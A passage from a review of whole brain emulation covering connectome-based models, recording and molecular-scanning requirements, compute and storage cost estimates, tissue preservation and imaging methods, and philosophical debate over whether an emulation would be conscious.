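Separate reward and punishment signals and the direction circuit's wiring still helped under every available procedure. The real direction circuit could hold a memory of the fly's heading in 42% of the 400 settings Liu tried, while the rewired version could not do so in any of them.

The result for the odour cells reversed when one unmeasured value changed, the share of active cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. Tuning the model to learn well favoured low shares, but imaging of real flies implies about 44%. Around that level, the model with the real wiring learned the task in only 1 of 120 settings, while versions with altered outputs learned in about 30% of settings. Real flies learn with the real wiring, so the model is probably missing something. Liu suggests that the missing element could be, among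 other possibilities, inhibition that differs between the subtypes.

Liu also rotated the connection patterns in the visual model by 180 degrees. The rotated network can detect motion almost as well as the original, with a median error of 5.36 against 5.25, if the program reading its output accounts for the rotation. With the original settings and readout, its error was 7.01, which is worse than scrambling the connection patterns (5.74) or always guessing that nothing moves (5.77). A poor score for altered wiring can therefore just mean that the settings don't suit it.

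The shuffling test by Shiu and colleagues may have this weakness, since the shuffled brains apparently kept the synaptic strength chosen for the real one. Their successful predictions about living flies are better evidence, because they don't depend on a comparison with shuffled wiring. Liu used simplified models and could use independent data to constrain only one value in one circuit. Still, comparisons between models with and without a biological mechanism need the same care.

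### How many neurons to record

Recordings can narrow down the values that a wiring map leaves open. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied how many recordings this takes. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain, and gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the teacher's settings for each neuron, such as how strongly the neuron responds to input. They then adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and checked its predictions for the rest.

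Wiring alone was often not enough to predict activity. Beiran reports in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* that networks with the same wiring can perform the same task with different dynamics. But when a "student" network with the wiring of a "teacher" network was also fitted to recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. Fitting to the recordings without the wiring failed. The method also worked with teachers based on real wiring from two fly circuits, one that controls movement in larvae and one that represents direction in adults.

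The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is always a mixture of ten patterns, recording a few dozen neurons might be enough. This is encouraging for large brains, as long as their activity is low-dimensional. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives some support for this, since its linear model of the fly brain predicts that small groups of neurons act largely independently. Experimenters would still need to stimulate those groups in living flies to confirm the prediction.

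A short recording could make a human brain seem simpler than it is, because it would probably miss patterns that appear only when a person speaks a rarely used language or recalls a particular childhood event. The student and teacher also followed the same kind of equations. If neuropeptides or internal sodium affect a real brain and the model has no variables for them, better settings for the existing variables can only partly compensate.

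There is less evidence from the cortex. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* reports that a simplified summary of cortical wiring accounted for 68% of the variation in the similarity between neurons' activity, compared with 56% for the full wiring map in a similarly simple model. This similarity is useful for knowing which neurons tend to be active together, but an emulation has to predict what each neuron does and when. The summary also discarded fine wiring, some of which may store individual memories.

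### Reading the missing values from molecules

Most people who wanted an emulation would not have detailed recordings of their brains. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the missing values from preserved tissue. The paper calls the program that would do this a compiler, after the software that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The program would take a scan showing the shapes of cells and synapses and the locations of important molecules, such as receptors and ion channels. From this it would estimate the settings for a simulation, including synaptic strengths, channel conductances and rules for learning, and the uncertainty in each.

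To train the compiler, researchers would record how a piece of living tissue responds to drugs and stimulation, then preserve and scan the same piece. A machine learning system could learn from many such pairs which molecular patterns go with which responses. It would not need recordings from every circuit, because it would learn about components such as synapses and stretches of dendrite, which occur throughout the brain. But Kording and colleagues think it would probably need examples from hundreds of kinds of synapse, each under several conditions. No suitable collection of paired recordings and scans exists yet.

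They want to judge the compiler by predictions about conditions it has not encountered:

- For a synapse, it should predict the size, timing and variability of responses, including under a drug left out of the training.
- For a cell, it should predict how firing changes with input, and how a new channel-blocking drug alters this.
- For a circuit, it should predict how activity changes when experimenters stimulate some of the neurons.

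They suggest starting with the retina, where experimenters control the light going in and can record the spikes coming out. They say the programme fails if the approach fails there. Experiments on the roundworm would test whether molecular labels improve on a wiring map researchers already have.

In the paper, Shiu and co-authors, including researchers who study synapses and imaging, hold that wiring without molecular information is not enough to determine a circuit's settings. They also expect the compiler to discard much of the molecular detail, since one fitted value could represent the combined effect of many molecules. An emulation could then benefit from a molecular scan without simulating the molecules.

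Researchers using the compiler would still have to choose which variables to simulate. Even if it estimated a neuron's pumps perfectly, the estimate would be useless in a model that holds sodium constant. A preserved brain also does not show which neuromodulators were active at a given moment in life. Kording and colleagues would handle this by training the compiler on tissue in several chemical states, so that it could predict how the settings change between them.

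### Removing neurons is different from removing biology

Another way to find out what a model needs is to remove parts of it. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) did this with a published simulation of the nerve cord circuits that make a fly walk. The full model has 4,604 neurons, but its creators had already found that 148 could produce the walking rhythm: one neuron that starts it, 144 motor neurons, and three that connect them. Mahdavi and colleagues found that this small circuit passed their test with all 32 new sets of parameters they tried, but always failed when they removed any one of the three connecting neurons.

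They also simulated a male fly's whole nervous system of 176,422 neurons. They kept all 18,752 sensory and motor neurons and searched for the fewest others that would preserve the motor output. They found that 93 others were enough, but only because the test allowed the output score to fall by up to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results concern the size of a model and don't directly test the importance of biological detail, because the neurons in both simulations were already simple units, with no separate ion channels, neuropeptides or internal sodium to remove. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that their results apply to particular simulations and do not show that an animal could do without the other neurons. An emulation also wouldn't benefit much from such small circuits, because it has to do everything the original brain did. In the walking model, the best circuits found for two different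 tasks used 11 connecting neurons in total and shared only three.

The method shows two ways that tests of biological mechanisms could mislead. Two neurons can each be dispensable as long as the other remains, so removing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Averages can also hide occasional failures. The 148-neuron circuit lost only 0.017 of its score on average but 0.332 in its worst run, and adding one more neuron reduced the worst loss to 0.004.

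### Choosing what to simplify

Linssen and Koene propose also using their test batteries for fidelity to decide what to simplify. A modeller would make several versions of a model, changing one feature at a time, and compare their scores. Tests of the network's activity can reveal numerical errors. For example, if a simulation updates its neurons too rarely, they can fire together when they should not. This error gradually disappears as updates become more frequent, so a modeller can shorten the interval between updates until the results stop changing.

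Tests of behaviour could include the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink colour of a word such as "red". Researchers have already used tests of visual sharpness to compare a detailed model of the visual cortex with a simplified one.

Linssen and Koene accept that nobody has agreed on which tests to use or what scores would count as close enough. They recommend checking whether each test gives consistent results. This also suggests a minimum standard, since a simplification is hard to fault if it changes a score by less than the person's own scores vary from day to day. But small errors from many simplifications could add up, so a builder would also have to test the simplifications together. Scores might also change because a person's outlook changes after becoming an emulation, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the emulation starts.

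### Testing one mechanism at a time

To address the dispute over biological detail, researchers need to make a similar comparison in a real circuit that is small enough to record, disturb and then scan. They would record it in several conditions, preserve it, and map its wiring and molecules. They would then build a basic model from the wiring, estimated synaptic strengths and cell types, and add one mechanism at a time, such as changes in sodium levels, neuropeptides, or separate channel settings for each neuron. They would also build the most detailed model they could and remove one mechanism at a time. If leftover sodium and a slow potassium channel both quieten a neuron after a burst, removing only one might make little difference, so they should also remove mechanisms in pairs, of which there are only 45 for ten mechanisms.

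The researchers would need to tune every version separately, with the same effort and within measured limits, and score it only on data they had not used for tuning. Ordinary activity is the easiest test, because degeneracy lets a wrong model match it. Predicting the effects of a new drug, or of switching off some neurons, is harder. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues) compared standard artificial networks with biologically constrained ones and found that the constraints improved predictions under new conditions.

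Another comparison would show whether a scanner has to measure a mechanism in every cell. Researchers could run the model with each neuron's own measured values, then run it again after swapping complete sets of values between neurons of the same type. If the predictions got no worse, a builder could use values from other brains. If they got worse, a scan would have to recover each cell's own values.

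Learning is harder to test, because the scan destroys the circuit before it can learn anything else. Researchers could compare how quickly the model learns and forgets with how quickly similar animals do. To test whether the model captures existing memories, they could train some flies to avoid one odour and others to avoid a second, then give the scans to modellers who did not know which odour each fly had learned to avoid. A model that captured nothing about the training would be right about half the time, with only about a 2% chance of being right for 15 or more of 20 flies. If a model based on wiring and synapse size failed this test, and one that also included a particular synaptic protein passed, that would be strong evidence that the scan needed to include the protein.

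## What each level of detail costs to scan, store and run

An emulation can't include every mechanism that might matter, because each one takes memory and processing power to run and may also require a higher-resolution microscope or another round of staining to measure. Too coarse a scan is harder to fix than too small a computer, because scanning usually destroys the tissue, whereas a faster computer can be bought later.

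### What the 2008 estimates assume

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to run a human brain in real time at most of the levels on their scale. The table shows when they expected a $1 million computer to be fast enough, based on the trend in supercomputers and on the slower trend in ordinary computers. (A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, and a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes.)

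| Level | Operations per second | Memory | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 petabytes | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1 exabyte | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | 10²⁶ | 10 exabytes | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 exabytes | 2052 | 2100 |
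| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10³⁰ | 1 zettabyte | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 310,000 zettabytes | 2111 | 2201 |

The electrophysiology row assumes that each neuron has 10,000 compartments and that the computer updates each compartment 10,000 times per second, using 1,000 operations each time:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ compartments = 10¹⁵ compartments

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ updates per second = 10²² operations per second

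The number of compartments matters most, because modellers disagree about it by a factor of thousands. With five compartments per neuron, the same calculation gives 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The original total of 10²² may also be ten times too high. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 1,000 operations is for simulating a compartment for a millisecond, which contains ten updates, so the total should probably be 10²¹.

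Some of their other figures also contain errors. The spiking network row lists 10¹⁸ operations per second, but its assumptions of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second give 10¹⁹. An appendix lists 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits of storage for a compartment model, and Zanichelli and colleagues repeat this figure as the top of the range of storage estimates. But 10¹⁵ compartments with 14 bytes each need only 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits.

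### Forecasts and real machines

For a project with $1 billion to spend, Sandberg and Bostrom made the dates about 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the ordinary one, which put 10¹⁸ operations per second at about 2008 or 2023. The 2008 date was far too early, since a record-setting supercomputer that year reached only 1.7 × 10¹⁵. The 2023 date was close. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million.

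Computers built for AI are faster still. The first 100,000 chips of xAI's Colossus cluster could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, though with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than those scientific simulations normally use. Clusters have since grown, but an emulation at the level of detail in the electrophysiology row would need 100 times as much computing as those chips provide, or ten times as much if 10²¹ is the right total. One at the level of the metabolome row would need 100,000 times as much.

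The forecast for memory was much too optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 10 petabytes of memory by 2019. The supercomputer El Capitan cost several hundred times as much and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

### Why memory and communication are the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the connections between chips, not arithmetic. Every two years, peak processing power has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, that makes processing about 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and connections 29 times.

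One estimate of computing needs covers two simplified models. The first uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The second gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and has synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. By this estimate, a fairly small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) should be enough for a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. A human brain would probably need a cluster on the scale of Colossus. Both models leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term synaptic change.

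Schons gives figures for the simplest case:

| Brain | GPUs | Memory | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About 20 | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ |
| Human | About 20,000 | 1–3 petabytes | About 10¹⁹ |

A rough calculation for the mouse shows that moving data limits the simulation's speed. If the computer reads 1 terabyte of neuron and synapse values every tenth of a millisecond, it has to move 10,000 terabytes per second. A modern GPU reads several terabytes per second from its own memory, so 20 GPUs can read only about 100 terabytes per second. The simulation would run about 100 times slower than a real brain, even if the chips could do the arithmetic faster.

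Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion point neurons on 14,012 GPUs, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Schons attributes the delay mainly to communication between the GPUs. The researchers inferred the wiring from brain images far too coarse to show individual cells, so the project tested the hardware and did not emulate anyone's brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it could reduce the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude. This helps less with detailed neuron models, because their voltages change continuously even when they are not firing.

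Detailed models are growing too. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a biophysically detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs over 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second (ICT&Health, *Supercomputing brings neuroscience into a new era*). The human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as that model. Multiplying Fugaku's capacity by that number gives about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second, which is between the original and corrected figures for electrophysiology. This is only a rough check, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum, where many are small cells that need few compartments.

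### Why slow processes add little computation

Many of the disputed mechanisms are slow, so a computer does not have to update them thousands of times per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives this as a reason why learning, neuromodulators and gene activity should add little to the computation needed to model neurons and synapses. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. These estimates are for matching the brain's abilities, and an emulation may need more.

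Simulating slow processes could take little compute in total, even if each event took many operations, because these events happen less often than spikes. Carlsmith compares them with the roughly 10¹⁴ spikes that cross the brain's synapses every second. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines appear or disappear over two weeks. Gene activity that changes within minutes counts as rapid, and the chemical reactions that neuromodulators set off typically take seconds.

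The same argument would lower the estimate for the metabolome, which is based on 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations, each updated 10,000 times per second with 1,000 operations per update. If ten updates per second were enough, the total would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²² operations per second, the same as for electrophysiology. A model would still need fast updates for concentrations that change quickly, such as calcium near an open channel, but could update the rest slowly.

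Carlsmith acknowledges that a slow change can depend on fast events. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order of spikes a few milliseconds apart, so the computer may have to check spike timing constantly even if the synapse rarely changes. Checking every synapse once per millisecond, at one operation per check, would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second.

However, simulating the hidden variables that make a synapse more or less stable would probably take a manageable amount of computation. In one experiment Carlsmith cites, researchers added 30 such variables to each synapse of an artificial network, and the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

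Dendrites could also take less computation than the compartment estimates suggest. In Carlsmith's example, adding up a point neuron's 1,000 inputs and working out whether it fires takes 1,010 operations. Grouping the inputs into ten branches, each of which transforms its own total, raises this to only 1,120. But if the computer has to update every branch at every time step, instead of only when spikes arrive, branches could multiply the computation by 100 or more. Carlsmith considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a large artificial network to imitate one cortical neuron, and using such a network for every neuron in a brain would take about 10²¹ operations per second.

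AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* argues that if glia did much more computation than neurons, they would probably use at least as much energy. This argument is weaker than the one from speed, because a process that uses little energy in a cell can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

In an emulation, a variable that changes slowly takes up as much memory as one that changes quickly, but the computer reads it less often, so it can keep it in slower, cheaper memory.

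### What survives preservation

A scan can only record what is still in the tissue. In their survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in which technicians pump aldehydes through the blood vessels to bind the brain's proteins in place. The technicians then add antifreeze and cool the brain until it becomes a glass-like solid, without forming damaging ice crystals.

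Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that researchers have shown the method preserves the connectome and the shapes and positions of glia. They also expect it to keep proteins, fats, carbohydrates, DNA and RNA in place, but the evidence is less direct. The method stops all electrical activity and lets ion concentration differences run down.

If the activity and the ion gradients are lost, an emulation will probably lack only the most recent memories. Only 15.2% of the neuroscientists in the survey thought that reading a memory might require measurements of chemical and electrical gradients. Losing the chemical tags on proteins would be more serious, if those tags determine how a synapse will change later. Enzymes can add or remove some tags within seconds or minutes, so a delay before the aldehydes arrive could alter them. Strong fixation can also stop antibodies from binding to a protein,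 so that the scanner can't detect it even though it is still present.

### What electron microscopes show

To prepare tissue for electron microscopy, researchers stain it with heavy metals that bind to membranes and dense clusters of protein. The microscope then images either a series of thin slices or the surface of a block as layers are removed. The images show the shapes of cells, the sizes of synapses and the thickness of myelin in fine detail, but they reveal little about which receptors and ion channels a membrane contains or which neurotransmitter a cell uses.

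The workshop behind the 2008 roadmap settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres (nm) for levels 4 to 6. Zanichelli and colleagues give 10 to 20 nm as the usual requirement for tracing neurons and finding synapses. At 10 nm, an image of a whole mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ points. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can record about 200 million points per second over long periods, so 20 of them would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging it in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes.

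Correcting errors in the traced neurons used to cost more than taking the images. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7–21 billion, compared with $200–300 million for imaging. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER has since cut the human work about 80-fold. Schons now expects a first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars at most, and extrapolates to about $100 billion for a first human one.

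### Adding labels with expansion microscopy

In expansion microscopy, researchers embed the tissue in a gel, loosen its proteins so they can move apart, and add water to make the gel swell. If the gel expands 16-fold, a microscope that resolves 320 nm can resolve 20 nm in the original tissue. Antibodies with fluorescent dyes can mark particular proteins in the same sample.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe several recent versions, which make different trade-offs between detail, volume and number of labels:

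| Method | Mouse brain tissue imaged | Detail | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICONN (2025) | 0.001 mm³ | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | Protein throughout the tissue, plus selected synaptic and gap junction proteins |
| PRISM (2025) | 0.01 mm³ | Fivefold expansion | 18 proteins that identify neurons, plus synaptic proteins |
| multiExR (2024) | Small samples | Images aligned to within 25–39 nm | More than 20 proteins |
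| ExA-SPIM (2024) | Whole brain | About 250 nm across, 750 nm in depth | A small share of neurons |

LICONN's images were detailed enough to trace neurons and find their synapses, but imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. A faster microscope could speed up LICONN, because the slow part was the imaging, not the chemistry. ExA-SPIM imaged a whole mouse brain in 24 hours per colour, but its images are too coarse to trace every neuron.

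Researchers may not have to stain for every protein. In the LICONN study, a machine learning program learned to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural image alone. This could save many rounds of staining, but only for molecules that leave a visible sign in the structure. The program could not distinguish two synapses that look identical but contain different amounts of PKMζ.

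PRISM makes neurons easier to trace by labelling them with proteins. Viruses deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes a different combination of them. A computer can use these combinations to recognise the same neuron on both sides of a damaged area. This made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than with a single colour. The brain has to be alive to make the markers, so a person would have to receive the viruses before death. Current viruses injected into the blood reach only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

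### Mapping gene activity

RNA is another source of information, because it shows which genes a cell was using. In spatial gene-expression mapping, researchers identify RNA molecules still in the tissue, so they know which cell each molecule came from. Researchers have used a version called BARseq to analyse millions of cells across whole halves of the mouse forebrain.

Such a map could identify each neuron's type and show which ion channels, pumps, neuropeptides and receptors the neuron had the RNA to make. An emulation's builder could use this to choose suitable channel values, or to work out which cells can exchange neuropeptides, as researchers did for the roundworm. But RNA does not show how much of a protein each synapse contains.

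The map would also have to be matched to the same brain's wiring. An Allen Institute project aims to link electron microscope images of up to 10 mm³ of mouse brain to cell types defined by gene activity. Knowing a cell's type might be enough for properties that all cells of that type share, but properties that depend on experience would still have to be measured separately.

### Storing the scan

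The images take up far more space than the emulation. Scanning a human brain at 10 nm resolution, with two bytes per point, would produce about 2.4 zettabytes for each label, roughly a million times the working memory of the simplest human model. Thirty labels would produce 72 zettabytes, more than four times the world's estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025.

Compression can shrink electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons. If it worked as well for labelled images, the 30-label scan would fit in about 0.6 zettabytes. Builders could save even more space by keeping only the traced cells and measured molecules, but they could not later search the images for something they had not known was important.

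### Cheap to run or cheap to measure

The details that are hardest to measure are often not the ones that are hardest to run:

| Detail | Cost of running it | Difficulty of measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 compartments per neuron | About 10,000 times the arithmetic of one compartment | Low, because a structural scan shows the branches |
| Electric fields | A grid covering the whole brain | None for the field itself, which the computer can calculate from the neurons' currents |
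| Gap junctions | One extra current for each | High without protein labels |
| Excitability of each neuron | 86 billion values, less than a terabyte | High, because nobody has shown how to infer it reliably from preserved tissue |
| Ten hidden values per synapse | About 10 petabytes, much of it rarely updated | Very high, because nobody knows which molecules to look for |
| DNA methylation in every neuron | Up to 0.6 exabytes, rarely updated | Very high, with millions of sites per cell |
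| Positions of single molecules | 10⁴³ operations per second | Far beyond current methods |

A builder can therefore postpone some decisions about how much detail to simulate. They could merge a neuron's branches into a few compartments in an early emulation and restore the branches later from the same scan, but they could not use that scan to restore a synaptic protein that nobody had labelled.

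Later experiments may show that other molecules matter, which is a reason to measure more of them than the first emulation will use, especially since a program that infers a neuron's settings from labelled tissue might combine many measurements into a single value. It is also a reason to prefer scanning methods that keep the tissue. Some electron microscopes destroy each layer after imaging it, but in array tomography, researchers collect the slices on a solid surface and can stain and image them again. If a later experiment showed that a certain protein predicted which synapses would last, they could stain the saved slices for it.

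## Whether consciousness needs more detail than behaviour

Even if an emulation matched the original person on every test of behaviour, people could still disagree about whether it was conscious, or whether it was that person. Sandberg and Bostrom set both questions aside as too hard to test, but the answers could change what a builder has to copy.

Here, a system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. Suppose two neurons have different ion channels but fire identically. Someone who only wants an emulation to do a job can model either one. Someone who wants it to be conscious has to decide whether the difference in ion channels could affect consciousness even though it doesn't affect firing. Emulating a particular person requires that person's own synaptic strengths, although a brain with somebody else's would presumably be just as conscious.

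### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, not on their material. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for applying this to consciousness. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a system's organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules that determine the next states and the outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation uses much the same ingredients. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences. The argument starts by supposing the opposite:

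1. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same organisation but no experience.
2. Replace the person's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to electrical and chemical signals exactly as its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.
3. By the end, the experience has gone. It must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. If it vanished, swapping one neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known basic law of nature has jumps like that.
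5. If it faded, someone halfway through (Chalmers calls him Joe) sees dull pink where he once saw bright red, but still says and judges that it is bright red. Joe reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so the copy is probably conscious.

Chalmers accepts that experience fades when people fall asleep, but notes that their abilities fade too. Some blind patients insist they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. John Searle suggested that Joe might realise he was going blind while his own voice said that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that this realisation would be a new belief, and that a brain with unchanged organisation could not form one.

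A second version concerns copies that have different experiences instead of none. In this thought experiment, surgeons install a silicon duplicate of a small part of the brain, with a switch between the duplicate and the original. If the two produced different colour experiences, flipping the switch would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, and the person would notice nothing even while staring at it. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe, but he offers both versions as arguments from plausibility, not proofs.

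The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, experience would change during the replacement whatever the person said about it. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) adds that people can undergo a change in experience without experiencing the change. That is true of things they aren't attending to, but it is less convincing for someone staring at the apple.

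### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that something else could fill each neuron's role, even if that role is complex. Chalmers says that if glia matter, they should be replaced too, and the same would apply to neuropeptides or a record of recent sodium. A point neuron would therefore fail as a substitute if it left out anything that affected the rest of the brain. The organisation has to be detailed enough to determine everything the person could do or say in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. On this view, consciousness needs no more detail than a complete account of behaviour does.

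If no chip could do a neuron's job, the principle could still be true, but we couldn't use it to conclude anything about silicon. As Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires.

An emulation also differs from a brain whose neurons have been replaced by chips, because one processor does the work of many neurons in turn. Chalmers tries to cover this case by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons, then gradually take over one another's jobs until a single person updates a written record of every neuron's state. He holds that the experience would continue if the pattern of causes did. Many people will find that harder to accept than the idea that experience would survive replacing neurons with chips.

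The argument supports emulation more strongly than simulation, such as replacing a large region with one program trained to imitate it. It relies on Joe's beliefs staying the same, but if the region held those beliefs, a program that matched its outputs might not preserve them.

### Godfrey-Smith on living activity

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, denies that the replacement could leave everything else unchanged. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he argues that a living cell works quite differently from a machine. Water molecules strike each large molecule in the cell trillions of times per second, and the cell works by biasing this random motion in useful directions. Responding also changes how a neuron will respond later, an effect that engineers design computers to avoid.

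A chip could therefore do roughly what a neuron does, but never exactly. It might respond a millisecond late, or vary less from one occasion to the next. As chips replaced more of the brain, these differences would add up and Joe's behaviour would change along with his experience, so he would not end up with an intact mind and inexplicably faded colours. Godfrey-Smith presents this as a kind of functionalism, in which silicon fails because it does different things, and what living cells do at a fine scale is part of the function that matters.

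Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, suggests that rhythms of electrical activity spreading across many cells might matter most. In one experiment, fruit flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates. A rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the fly's brain could lock onto the flicker of either object. When the researchers used a reward circuit to make the less attractive object more interesting, the rhythm locked onto that one. This links the rhythm to attention, in a brain built very differently from ours. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on such rhythms together with synaptic connections. Block asked why flickering electric lights, which might disturb these rhythms, have no obvious effect on experience, and Godfrey-Smith concedes this is a good question.

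Chalmers replies to the point about small differences that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to give a response that the neuron might have given. This is like the looser standard of accuracy that Sandberg and Bostrom propose. Godfrey-Smith answers that the rules governing a neuron's responses keep changing as it works, so small differences compound. But an emulation can include rules for those changes, and the original brain would also have turned out differently if its noise had been different, so compounding is a serious problem mainly if the errors are biased.

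Godfrey-Smith's argument also gets weaker as emulations get better. If an emulation answered every question as the original would, a few milliseconds late, but felt almost nothing, it would be as wrong about itself as Joe is. Godfrey-Smith can reply that the internal differences are large even when the differences in behaviour are small. That may be so, but he would need a reason to think those particular differences affect experience.

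Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that the attempt to link experience to metabolism fails, largely because of the way metabolism divides into modules. If it divides this way, a model might include only the modules that affect signalling.

### Cao on neurons with many jobs

The philosopher Rosa Cao, who influenced Godfrey-Smith, gives more specific reasons to doubt that a neuron's role can be separated from its chemistry. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution thoroughly entangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing. ATP, for example, both fuels cells and carries signals between them. Cao also counts changes inside a neuron as part of its output, because they alter how it responds later. A substitute that did all this might have to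 be chemically very similar to a neuron.

Seth recounts Cao's example of nitric oxide, which passes straight through membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. This is a strong objection to putting chips in a living brain, but a weaker one to emulation, because an emulation also simulates the neighbouring cells and can store the nitric oxide concentration as one number for each cube of a grid. How small the cubes must be depends on scale separation, which experiments can measure.

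Cao's stronger objection is that emulation may need too much computation. Simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount, so a simulation that is possible in theory may be impossible in the time and space available. This objection would be decisive if the emulation had to track single molecules, but it matters much less if tracking concentrations is enough.

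Cao's doubts apply only to copying the full range of an organism's mental life, and Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about copying narrow abilities. Cao also takes no position on whether the same organisation would guarantee the same experience, so someone could accept both Cao's argument and Chalmers's.

### Thagard on energy

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that real information processing depends on energy and that energy depends on materials, so information processing depends on materials. A brain uses only about 20 watts, which its cells get from glucose, while a traditional supercomputer can need thousands. Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because A can depend on B and B on C without A depending on C, and concludes only that thinking is tied to its material in some important real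 cases.

Energy may well explain why evolution did not produce brains that work like digital computers. Seth describes a related idea called mortal computation. Keeping software independent of its hardware requires constant error correction, which uses energy, so an efficient brain probably has no separate program to copy to another machine. An emulation could still approximate what the brain does, using more energy. Neither argument shows that an emulation with enough electricity would lack anything. Thagard accepts that some future simulations might be conscious, but finds it equally plausible that they won't be, just as simulated ocean waves are not wet.

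Limits on energy and hardware could make an emulation run slowly. Chalmers concedes that the switching argument can't directly compare circuits that run at different speeds, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed experience. A slow emulation would keep the order and relative timing of its internal events. If its surroundings were simulated at the same pace, it would have no way to notice the slowdown.

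### Seth on living material

Seth, a neuroscientist, defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He points out that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware. For instance, some spikes may protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the same spike could both carry a signal and help maintain the cell.

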